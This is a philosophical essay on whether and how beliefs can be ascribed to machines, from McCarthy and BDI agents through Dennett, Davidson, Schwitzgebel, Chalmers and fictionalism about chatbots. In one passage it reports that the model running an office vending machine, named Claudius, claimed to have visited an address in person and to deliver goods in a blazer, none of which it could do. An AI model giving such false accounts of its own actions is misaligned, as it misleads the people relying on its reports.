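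McCarthy defined what makes an assignment of beliefs good. The formula β(W, M, B) means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. It is "second-order" because it makes a claim about B, which is a scheme for assigning beliefs. A good scheme may assign false beliefs, as long as we would expect the machine to have them.

McCarthy's conditions for a good scheme for ascribing beliefs are deliberately loose. The beliefs should include fairly obvious consequences of one another and be as consistent as possible. They should change sensibly, through inference, observation or messages, and not too fast. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals, and if it makes assertions, it should believe them unless we are ascribing a goal that involves lying. We will sometimes want to include beliefs about its own beliefs. We should prefer the scheme that ascribes fewer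 beliefs, provided it accounts for as much.

Suppose the delivery robot has only three states.

| State | How the robot enters it | What the robot does | Beliefs under scheme B₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It starts the day | Takes the corridor | The corridor is clear. The courtyard is clear. |
| 2 | Its sensor detects an obstacle in the corridor | Goes by the courtyard | The corridor is blocked. The courtyard is clear. |
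| 3 | Its sensor then detects an obstacle in the courtyard | Stops and displays "No way through" | The corridor is blocked. The courtyard is blocked. There is no way through. |

B₁ also gives the robot the goal of delivering the parcel by the shortest clear route. B₁ fits McCarthy's conditions well. The beliefs change when the robot observes something, "There is no way through" follows from the other two beliefs in state 3, and the robot's movements serve its goal.

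A second scheme, B₂, swaps "clear" and "blocked" throughout and gives the robot the goal of taking the shortest *blocked* route. It explains every movement just as well, but it implies that detecting an obstacle makes the robot believe the way is clear, and that the robot's display is a lie. The conditions on observation and assertion therefore count against B₂. A third scheme, B₃, adds to B₁ the belief that Wellington won at Waterloo. This belief explains nothing further, so we should prefer B₁. For the same reason, we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone.

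A fourth scheme, B₄, is harder to dismiss. It is the same as B₁, except that in state 1 it leaves out the belief that the courtyard is clear. This makes it simpler, but the robot must then learn that the courtyard is clear by detecting an obstacle in the corridor, which is odd. Perhaps B₁ and B₄ are both reasonably good. McCarthy's rule for such cases is that a machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good scheme ascribes that belief to it in that state. So in state 1 the robot believes that the corridor is clear, but we can't say that it believes that the courtyard is clear.

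This method does not require the robot to contain sentences, since we choose the language in which we express its beliefs for our own convenience. But the method uses more than outward behaviour, because a good scheme should also make sense of changes in the robot's internal state. A discovery about the inside of a machine could therefore give McCarthy a reason to revise an ascription.

McCarthy did not expect to find radically different schemes that were equally good. He compared the problem to breaking a code, where we almost never find two ciphers that both turn the text into a plausible message, unless the text is very short. The exception is awkward for him, because the thermostat and the three-state robot are so simple that they resemble very short texts. He also argued that if rival schemes were common, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances.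 That is some evidence about people, but a machine may work quite differently. McCarthy left the conditions vague on purpose, and Brafman and Tennenholtz later set out to formalise this way of modelling machines in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997).

### Programs with a built-in store of beliefs

Some designers give a program explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, so an observer doesn't have to infer them. Researchers call these BDI systems. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* describes an early example, a mobile robot that could reason about its own beliefs, desires and intentions because its program represented them explicitly.

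The third store reflects an argument by the philosopher Michael Bratman that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995) also gave a practical reason for it in *BDI Agents*. A program that reconsiders its choice at every step may run out of time to act, and one that never reconsiders may persist with a plan that can no longer work. A BDI program therefore stores the plan it has chosen. In each cycle it looks at new events, generates options, adds the ones it selects to its intentions and carries out any action that is due. It then drops whatever it has achieved or now finds impossible.

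Rao and Georgeff described an air-traffic system of this kind, called OASIS, which was being tested at Sydney airport. It had a separate agent for each arriving aircraft, and up to seventy or eighty agents could run at once. One agent worked out the landing order and kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it work out a new order. An engineer who wondered why the order had not changed could look up what the agent believed about the next aircraft.

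If the delivery robot were a BDI system, a technician could read the entry "corridor blocked" in its store of beliefs, so ascribing that belief to the robot would describe what was stored there. Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, write that traditional AI "internalizes the intentional stance". Rao and Georgeff thought that designers could specify a system in terms of beliefs and desires even if it had no such stores. They recommended including the stores because they make a system easier to build, check and maintain, and help it communicate with people.

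However, a designer can't turn a database into beliefs by labelling it "beliefs". Shoham points out that if such labels were arbitrary, we could exchange "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components F112 and F358. He asks for a precise theory of belief that roughly fits the ordinary use of the word, and a demonstration that the component obeys it. The theory must also be useful in analysing or designing the machine. The delivery robot's unread log file would not meet these requirements even if it were called "beliefs".

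Even a store that meets McCarthy's conditions may not match the beliefs an observer would ascribe. Rao and Georgeff let their working system store only simple facts about the present, with no "if" or "or", to keep it fast. A robot like this could store "corridor blocked" and "courtyard blocked" without storing "no way through", although McCarthy's conditions count in favour of ascribing that belief too. McCarthy hoped that for a program designed to reason from stored sentences, his definition would identify those sentences as its beliefs. He said he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if an entirely different set did as well or better.

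Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, define machine knowledge without reference to such stores. They say that a component knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the whole system in which the component's own state is the same. If the three-state robot can get into state 2 only when there is an obstacle in the corridor, then in state 2 it knows that there is one, whether or not it has stored that fact. The robot can't use this knowledge to answer questions, and this notion of knowledge is a tool for its designer. Since nothing can know a falsehood, the definition doesn't cover the mistaken beliefs that McCarthy was looking for in his heating system.

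Designers now apply the same scheme to agents built around language models. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches beliefs to the agent's memory and its record of the world's state, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and its calls to other software. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program must adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. A technician can read that program's memory as easily as the store in a BDI robot. But nobody has put a labelled store of beliefs inside the language model itself, so anyone who wants to say what it believes must still ascribe beliefs to it.

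## Interpretivism: to believe is to be interpretable as believing

McCarthy's method assigns beliefs to a machine's internal states, so we can use it only if we know something about those states. Someone playing chess against a computer usually knows nothing about them, but still has to guess what the computer will do next. Dennett (1971) began with this problem in *Intentional Systems*, and over the next decade it led him to a theory of what it is to believe something.

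### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The player could treat the computer as a physical object and trace the electric currents through it until they produced a move. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*. It would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. In practice, people take this stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong. For example, they can easily predict that an unplugged computer won't respond.

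If the player has a copy of the program, she could instead follow its instructions herself and see which move they lead to. This is the *design stance*, which requires no knowledge of the circuits but assumes that they work as the designer intended. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

She can still take the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) sets out the steps. She first decides to treat the computer as a rational agent. Then she works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. It should know the rules and where every piece stands, and perhaps also that she is too fond of exchanging knights and bishops. Next she works out what it ought to want, such as to checkmate her and keep its own pieces. Finally, she asks what a rational agent with these beliefs and desires would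 do, and predicts that the computer will do it. If taking her knight would lose the computer a rook a few moves later, she predicts that it will leave the knight alone.

Often no single move stands out as the best, but she can still narrow the many legal moves to the half a dozen or so that are likely to be reasonable. Her method takes a risk that the design stance avoids, because it assumes that the program is a good one. If the programmer overlooked a trap, the computer may make a move that falls into it, and she will have to assume that it is less rational next time.

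To decide what a system ought to believe, Dennett also says, we should ascribe to it all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within its reach. This is why we doubt a man who says he didn't know the gun was loaded if he watched someone load it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the bar stool is right that he is in a bar, that there is a stool in front of him and that he seems to see a snake. Similarly, if the delivery robot takes a clear corridor to be blocked, we look for something like a smear on its sensor.

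In 1971, Dennett's definition left open whether such systems really have beliefs. He said that we could call what we ascribe to the computer beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" and would predict the same moves either way. By 1981 he held a much stronger view, which he called his "perverse claim". On this view, a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, and it has whatever beliefs we ascribe to it under the most predictive interpretation.

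Interpretivism seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose a belief and a desire to fit. But an engineer who knows a thermostat's wiring doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to it either, and a sufficiently clever engineer might not need to ascribe any to us. It would be very odd if we stopped having beliefs whenever such an engineer observed us.

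### Patterns that are really there

Dennett replied with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the stock market particle by particle. They watch a broker telephone an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and foresee every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways without changing what the market did next. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed something about the market, however good their predictions are. All of these actions would be orders for 500 shares, and we can recognise this only by treating people as having beliefs and desires.

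Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea more exact. He had a computer print pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which made five black bars. The program then changed some of the dots in each picture at random. One can send such a picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), or by giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern in the data is real if some description of the data uses it and is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

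Suppose that the rule takes 50 bits to state, and that one per cent of the dots are wrong. There are then nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the whole description takes 140 instead of 900. The bars are a real pattern in this picture. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions one by one would take 2,250 bits, which is far too many. But there are more economical codes, and the best possible one needs on average about

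900 × (¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ 4/3) ≈ 730 bits.

The rule brings the total to 780 bits, which is still a saving. If half the dots are wrong, even the best code needs 900 bits for the exceptions, and the total with the rule is 950. The picture then has no pattern of bars, although the same program produced it.

In the same way, "it wants to win and can see three moves ahead" may describe a chess computer's games far more briefly than a list of its moves, even if we have to add some blunders as exceptions. This difference in length does not depend on the observer, but it doesn't by itself show that the pattern is one of belief. The porter's rule about Tuesdays would also shorten a record of the delivery robot's trips, so the receptionist's ascription has to do better than that rule. It would do better if the decorators changed their day.

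We also can't tell from a real pattern what process produced it. Dennett made similar bars by a different process, which began with black dots scattered most thickly around five vertical lines. The computer repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the majority colour, which slowly sharpened the edges. No step used a rule about bars ten dots wide. Jerry Fodor thought that the pattern we describe in terms of beliefs must also exist as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replied that it might, but that we don't have to assume this to explain why ascribing beliefs works so well.

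### Davidson's charitable interpreter

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. An interpreter in a country whose language she has never heard might notice that a man says "es regnet" when it is raining. To know what he means, she needs to know what he believes, but his words are her main evidence for what he believes. If she allowed that he might be wrong about everything, she could translate the sentence as "the sun is shining" and conclude that he was mistaken about the weather. So she has to assume that he is mostly right about his surroundings and that his beliefs are largely consistent. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

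Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, explains that for Davidson charity is more than a useful starting point, because the interpretation that makes the man most intelligible as a rational agent determines what he believes. Charity is therefore a further reason to reject the scheme that swapped "clear" and "blocked" in the delivery robot's beliefs.

But Davidson also held that there is no thought without communication. He thought we get the idea that a belief can be true or false by comparing our responses to a shared world with other people's. A robot that only ever says "No way through" hardly makes such comparisons. Dennett, by contrast, was willing to say that a clam believes there is danger about, because this helps us predict when it will open its shell. So they disagree about which things have beliefs, as well as about the test an interpretation has to pass.

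### How much of belief is interpretation

Mölder places his own view of interpretation between two extremes, which he calls *revelationism* and *pure ascriptivism*. According to revelationism, interpretation only helps us discover beliefs that exist independently of it. According to pure ascriptivism, having a belief is nothing more than being interpretable as having it. On Mölder's view, *intermediate ascriptivism*, interpretation uncovers a pattern that the interpreter has not simply projected, but a full account of the pattern must still mention interpretation.

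In Mölder's account, a person has a belief if it is "canonically ascribable" to them. Roughly, this means that ordinary people competent in everyday psychology would ascribe it on the available evidence, and that nobody would have a warranted objection. He doesn't use an ideal interpreter as the standard, because ordinary people could never meet that standard.

Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, argues that Mölder should have gone further. Slors worries about a common reading of interpretivism on which nobody really has beliefs and we only talk as if people do. Dennett once encouraged this reading by remarking that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs" (quoted by Fodor and Lepore in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*).

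To pretend that John believes something, we need some idea of what he would be like if he did believe it. The word "believes" might have a meaning beyond our practice of ascribing beliefs. Many people picture a belief as a hidden inner cause, so perhaps they think the word refers to one. If there is no such cause, they are talking as if there were one whenever they ascribe a belief. Slors thinks that intermediate ascriptivism allows for this because it denies that being interpretable as having a belief is all there is to having one.

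Pure ascriptivism leaves no room for it. In Slors's example, to say that John believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands is to say what he would do in various situations. He would say "Amsterdam" if somebody asked him, and would point to the right place on a map. Our practice of ascribing the belief determines which situations matter. If John would do all of this, he lacks nothing that a real believer has, and we have nothing to pretend. (We can still pretend that Donald Duck has beliefs, because Donald is a drawing and would not do anything.)

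The argument is good if pure ascriptivism is right about what "believes" means. But if people use the word to refer to inner causes, then Slors either has misdescribed what they mean or is proposing a new meaning. A fictionalist could accept the proposal and add that, in the old sense, nobody believes anything. Slors takes a partial answer from Gilbert Ryle. We can tell intelligent behaviour from a sneeze before we know what causes either, so the supposed inner cause plays no part in how we use the word "intelligent", and Slors thinks "believes" works in the same way. This shows that we can use the word without knowing about causes, but the word could still refer to them. People recognised gold, and referred to the metal, long before they knew what it was made of. Mölder denies in *Mind Re-ascribed* that his own theory is a form of instrumentalism or fictionalism.

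### Superficialism and schmelief

Interpretivism is one of the views that Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, calls superficialism. According to superficialists, whether something has a belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how it acts and would act. The structure of its brain or program matters only because it produces these facts. Behaviourists are superficialists too. They would have to say that if a piece of balsa wood somehow always acted like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous.

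Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain presumably makes her seek out company, but what makes her an extravert is that she tends to act, think and feel as extraverts do. If we met someone with the same tendencies but a very different brain, we would call him an extravert too.

In his main practical argument, Schwitzgebel imagines that your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan reacts to them exactly as she does, inwardly and outwardly, but has a quite different internal architecture. Even if we reserved the word "belief" for Trina and said that Jordan has a "schmelief", anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what they share. Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve", which would be more useful than the other two words, and which we could apply to a new acquaintance without knowing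 how they are built. He concludes that this is what we meant by "believe" all along, or at least should have meant.

Many people want a diamond from a mine even if a laboratory can make one that sparkles just as much, but they have reasons to care about more than the surface, such as rarity and price. It's hard to think of a similar reason to care whether Jordan believes or schmelieves. If we knew that he was built differently, we might be less sure how he would react in unfamiliar circumstances. But then we would be doubting whether he has all of Trina's tendencies, and in the example he does.

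Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface. When we ask what a friend thinks of our clothes, we care about what she silently thinks and feels as well as what she will say. If she praised them while inwardly recoiling, we would not say that she simply believed they were attractive. On his preferred view, a delivery robot that experiences nothing could be at most a borderline believer, however well it finds its way. This fits what we care about in our friends, but it fits poorly with the word "surface", which he explains in terms of facts that people can readily observe. Whether a robot is conscious may be among the hardest facts about it to discover. Schwitzgebel recognises this difficulty, and offers the word "belief*" for talking about robots and language models without settling whether they are conscious.

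### Whether belief depends on other people's opinions

Although interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it, most deny that other people could change what I believe by changing their minds about me. Slors says that behaviour is interpretable in a certain way if the interpretation would give good predictions or explanations, and whether it would do so is not up to the interpreter. Dennett likewise says that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it works is a matter of objective fact.

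This reply appeals to an interpretation that nobody may ever have made, so we need to know who could have made it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, fills the gap with an "Ideal Interpreter", and states the theory as follows:

x believes that p if and only if, were there a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, she would be disposed to ascribe to x the belief that p.

We can't stipulate that the ideal interpreter already knows what x believes, because that would make the theory empty. In Byrne's account of Dennett, she is a perfected ordinary observer who uses our everyday methods but never misapplies them or loses concentration, and she may watch x through hidden cameras. Davidson's ideal interpreter is more like a visiting scientist who works from a record of what people say and when.

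Byrne then describes someone walking alone in a forest who catches sight of a rabbit in the long grass and soon forgets it. For a moment the walker believed that there was a rabbit ahead. But he behaved exactly as he would have if he had not seen it, so even a perfect observer would not ascribe the belief to him. Byrne doubts that looking inside the walker's head would help. Even if a light marked "rabbit" came on in there, nothing in the idea of belief guarantees that an interpreter could tell from it what he believed. If we defined the belief as the light being on, the theory would no longer need an interpreter.

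The walker really had the belief, because if he had met a rabbit hunter just afterwards, he would have told the hunter about the rabbit. In *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, Cameron (2013) uses such possibilities to defend interpretivism. She says that a person is interpretable as having a thought if their actual situation provides enough evidence for it, or if at least one suitable situation that did not arise would have provided enough. Meeting the hunter seems to be such a situation. With a robot, we can sometimes find out what would have happened. Engineers could copy its state as it passed an open door, then run the copy with the corridor blocked to see whether it goes back to the door.

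Byrne had considered giving his interpreter this sort of knowledge, and objected that she would then be nothing like an ordinary observer, who doesn't know so much about what people would have done. The extra knowledge also doesn't deal with all his cases. He imagines a man with astonishing eyesight and hearing who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter came to watch, he would notice her and lose the belief. Restricting the theory to people whom someone is actually interpreting would leave everyone else's beliefs unexplained. In Byrne's view, Davidson and Dennett rejected the idea of the mind as a private theatre but replaced it with a theatre open to the public.

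Pure ascriptivists could do without the Ideal Interpreter. Slors's account refers to what John would do, whether or not anyone could discover it. This handles the rabbit easily, but it makes interpretation look unnecessary, because John's tendencies seem to be enough for him to have the belief. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, replies that something has to determine which tendencies make up a particular belief. John has countless tendencies, and nothing in them groups answering "Amsterdam" with pointing at a map. Curry argues that they form a belief only because they fit a model that people use to understand one another.

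Curry accepts that there could be no beliefs without interpreters who have such models. He compares a belief to the nutritiousness of a peach. Without digestive systems, a peach would contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. This is hard to accept in the case of animals that lived before there were interpreters, unless our present models can apply to them too. But it is much less alarming than the original objection. If Curry is right, people's models determine what counts as believing that the corridor is blocked, while the robot's own tendencies determine whether it counts.

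### Two interpretations that fit equally well

People's models may differ, however, and even those who share a model may apply it differently. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who have each interpreted a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and over the years their predictions are about equally good. Each regards his own failures as noise and can find no pattern in them that would improve his predictions. One day Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Whoever is wrong can treat it as one more exception, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be there, and that there may be no further fact about which man has described Ella's real beliefs.

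Davidson thought that rival interpretations were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett replies that Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether the pond will freeze. Davidson saw no good reason to accept that two interpretations that differ in this way could be equally correct, since they could not both make Ella equally intelligible. Mölder would tell Brown and Jones to keep revising, which is sensible advice but doesn't guarantee that they will ever agree.

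Curry thinks such cases are common and don't depend on ignorance of the facts. He describes a churchgoer who has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed. Her deacon takes her at her word and says she does not believe in the resurrection. Her priest says she does, because he thinks taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. According to Curry, she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not the deacon's, and both men can be right.

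This may be fair to the priest and the deacon, but it leaves them less to disagree about than they supposed. If each is saying only how well she fits his own model, they could both accept the whole description of her and stop arguing. They would still have to decide how to counsel her, and perhaps that was the real disagreement. Curry also points out that people from the same culture usually have very similar models, so most ascriptions will vary little between them.

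Simple machines are easier to interpret in rival ways than people are. Dennett observes that a thermostat's control mechanism, connected to different equipment, could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism makes its states about heat. But we could give the device an eye that recognises shivering people, let it work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and leaves fewer sensible interpretations of its states. Eventually only one may be left in practice, though Dennett says this could never be guaranteed in principle. He adds that such a versatile device would need a very complicated interior, so even a theory based only on behaviour severely limits what a believer can be like inside.

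## Ascribing beliefs while leaving open whether they are real

An interpretivist who can make good sense of a chatbot's behaviour will conclude that it really has beliefs. Chalmers observes that most philosophers would not, because they don't think behaving like a believer is enough to be one. But they use chatbots too, and need some way to talk about what chatbots do.

Suppose a hospital has a chatbot on its website. Last week the wards moved the end of visiting hours from eight o'clock to nine, but nobody updated the page the chatbot uses. When a man asks whether he can see his mother at half past eight, it tells him to come earlier. He complains to the receptionist, who says, "The chatbot believes that visiting ends at eight." She wants to be able to say this without first deciding what a belief is.

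### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers's word "quasi-belief" lets us describe a machine in terms of beliefs without deciding whether it really has them. He defines it exactly as interpretivists define belief: a system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists offer this as a theory of belief, which other philosophers can reject, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what a new word means. He does the same for "quasi-desire". Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or a sentence stored in the head, can therefore use the word without changing their view of belief. Whether a given chatbot has quasi-beliefs is still a question of fact, since its behaviour might make no sense on any reasonable scheme.

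Chalmers thinks this keeps many of the benefits of interpretivism without its drawbacks. If a language model quasi-believes that a solution would be the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will give that solution. In the same way, the receptionist can expect the chatbot to turn away the next person who asks about half past eight. Some philosophers doubt that she has explained anything unless the states are real, but she can make the prediction whether or not they are right.

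The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether the belief or agent is real. In the abstract of a lecture on the subject, Chalmers calls language models "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more. People have quasi-beliefs too, because anyone who believes something and acts on it can usually be interpreted as believing it. So the claim that a chatbot has *only* a quasi-belief goes beyond the definition and needs an argument.

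Chalmers admits that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover all of it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we learn little about language models from a notion that applies so easily. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's typed remarks back into questions, might count as quasi-desiring to know more about those people, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot does not feel like a matter of degree.

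The difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot may still be partly one of degree. An interpreter can credit ELIZA with one desire and hardly any beliefs, and the interpretation fails as soon as somebody asks it when visiting hours end. A modern chatbot supports a great many ascriptions that fit together. But Congdon is right that however many quasi-beliefs we ascribe, we still won't know whether any of them is a belief. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to find out, though Chalmers has given them a way to talk about these systems in the meantime.

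Another objection is that language models are too erratic to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to make a model interpretable. The model can have quasi-beliefs about the many things on which its behaviour is steady, and lack them where it contradicts itself. He thinks experience with current models shows that this core is fairly extensive. Congdon doubts that it matters much, because a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if a user tells it to act as a villain.

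The villain is not a clear counterexample. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't acquire a murderer's beliefs, and we can tell from how she behaves after the play. If the model goes back to its old answers as soon as the user ends the game, a good interpretation might be that it quasi-believed them throughout and was acting. If it never goes back, perhaps its quasi-beliefs have changed. The answer also depends on what has the quasi-beliefs. Chalmers takes it to be the thread of a conversation, while *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours a running instance of the model.

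Even when a machine states something consistently, ascribing the matching belief to it can mislead us about what else it will do. If we say that a colleague believes visiting hours end at eight, we expect her to tell a man whose train arrives at 8:15 that he will be too late. A chatbot might repeat the closing time correctly every time and still recommend that train. With a machine, we have to check separately for the behavior we would ordinarily expect from a belief.

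### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" does much the same job as "quasi-belief", but it leaves open a different question, whether machines are conscious. Scientists and the public have mostly agreed that AI systems are not conscious in any meaningful way, but he thinks this agreement might soon break down and that nothing will replace it for a long time. People will still want to say what a machine knows. A system has a belief* if it tends to behave in the right ways and to enter internal states that we can define by the behaviour they lead to.

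For a language model to believe* that P, Schwitzgebel suggests roughly these conditions:

1. When someone asks directly about P, the model consistently outputs P or something to the same effect.
2. It often outputs P when P bears on something else that it is writing.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of P, or text that we would naturally read as admitting ignorance about P. The same goes for whatever follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
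4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to the truth of what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

The train example tests the fourth condition. We could test the fifth by telling the chatbot that the hours have changed. If it then answers nine, it has responded to evidence as a believer should, but if it also answers nine whenever a user merely sounds annoyed, we have less reason to credit it with any belief* about the hours.

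In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and correctly arrived at cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models probably had no beliefs* on these subjects, although they were very consistent about Paris being the capital of France. Both models are now old, so the examples illustrate how to apply the conditions better than they show what today's chatbots believe*. He also warned against setting the standard too high, since people are inconsistent too; an ascription only needs to be good enough for its purpose.

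He thinks it will be practically impossible to avoid such talk about robots. His example is a nursing assistant that fetches a patient's pills. Suppose someone moves the pills while the robot is out of the room, as psychologists move a toy to test whether a child understands false belief. At pill time the robot goes to the old drawer. If it can speak, it may say that the pills are supposed to be there and ask whether anybody has moved them. It will not hold out an empty hand to the patient. Saying that it believed* the pills were in the drawer explains all of this behavior.

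If scientists somehow established that the nursing robot feels nothing, Schwitzgebel would conclude that it is at best an in-between case of a believer, but still a perfectly good believer*. On Chalmers's account, the discovery would not settle whether the robot's quasi-beliefs are beliefs unless we also knew that belief requires feeling, and his definition leaves that open.

### Chatbots as characters

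Fictionalists reject the literal claim and go on talking as before. Since they are only taking part in a pretence, as Drayson explains in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* (2021), they don't commit themselves to the existence of the things they mention. (Slors's complaint that such a pretence needs something to pretend is aimed at fictionalism about people.)

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, begins by arguing that, according to the main theories of meaning, what chatbots say is meaningless. Many philosophers hold that words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate by them, and the chatbots of the time had no such intentions. Others require a suitable causal connection between the speaker's words and the things they stand for, or a speaker who follows conventions and could have done otherwise. Yet a person can ask Siri for the capital of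 Burkina Faso and learn that it is Ouagadougou.

Mallory's solution is that we play a game of make-believe. He borrows from Kendall Walton the idea of a prop, an object whose real properties determine what the players should imagine. If an actor uses a banana as a dagger and drops it, the audience should imagine that he has dropped his dagger. The text on the screen is a prop, and we imagine the chatbot as a character who wrote it. Nobody needs to have intended the text to mean anything, just as the farmer who grew the banana didn't intend it to be a dagger.

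People can learn about the real world from games of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks us to imagine Italy as a boot, but also tells us where Crotone is. "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is literally false, in Mallory's view, because Siri doesn't say anything. But we can drop the pretence that Siri speaks and still learn when the film starts. Whether to trust the answer depends on how the system works. A pocket calculator doesn't know what numerals are, just as a Ouija board doesn't know the alphabet, but the calculator's results are reliably correct.

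Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023, that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, quotes their hope that we can then use everyday psychology "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism". The proposal works well for some odd behaviour. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices under the name Claudius, Claudius said that it had visited an address in person, and that it would deliver goods itself in a blue blazer and a red tie. The system could do neither. It is hard to make sense of a quasi-belief about wearing a blazer, but easy to understand the system as playing a character who wears one.

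Shanahan leaves open whether systems built on language models could have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words like "knows" and "believes" can lead us to see these systems as more human than they are, and advised us to keep reminding ourselves how they work. Some readers took this to mean that a language model is nothing but its mechanism, a reading that Shanahan (2024) corrects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He thinks that belief is bound up with behaviour, and that a bare language model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. The word "belief" needs fewer caveats as the system gains abilities such as using tools, seeing images or controlling a robot's body. The hospital's chatbot is a little way up this scale, because it consults a page that can be checked against the wards.

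On the stronger view, chatbots play roles and have no mental states at all. Shevlin constructs this view from the proposal in order to criticise it. When an actor improvises an angry man, we don't think the man exists, but we do think the actor intends to portray him, and this intention is why the actor keeps behaving like an angry man. If nobody is behind the chatbot's character, it is unclear why treating the character as a person predicts the chatbot's behaviour so well.

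A defender might compare the chatbot to a Surrealist parlour game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result often makes sense although no one person is its author. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early language models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than assistants trained to keep a steady character. One could then say that the assistant's trainers are its authors, but authors decide in advance what their characters will do, whereas the assistant has to respond to photographs and web pages that its trainers never saw. This objection has some force, but it shows only that something in the system keeps the character steady. Showing that this something has beliefs of its own would take a further argument.

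### What each speaker can infer

The receptionist commits herself to different things when she says "The chatbot believes that visiting ends at eight", depending on which of these views she holds. A colleague might instead deny that chatbots have beliefs and refuse to pretend that they do.

| Speaker | What she is willing to assert | What she says if it turns out that the chatbot really does have this belief |
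|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | The chatbot quasi-believes that visiting ends at eight. | Nothing that she asserted was wrong. |
| Fictionalist | In the game we play with it, the chatbot believes that visiting ends at eight. Outside the game, it does not. | Her denial was wrong, though the game was useful. |
| Plain denier | The chatbot does not believe this. It produces the words "Visiting ends at eight" when people ask. | Her denial was wrong. |

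All three can predict that the chatbot will turn away the next person who wants to come at half past eight. The denier may have to base her prediction instead on the fact that the chatbot copies its answers from an old page. If she doesn't know about the page, she can still say that the chatbot will respond much as a person with that belief would. She would then be relying on the same interpretation as the agnostic, except that she wouldn't apply the word "belief" to the chatbot.

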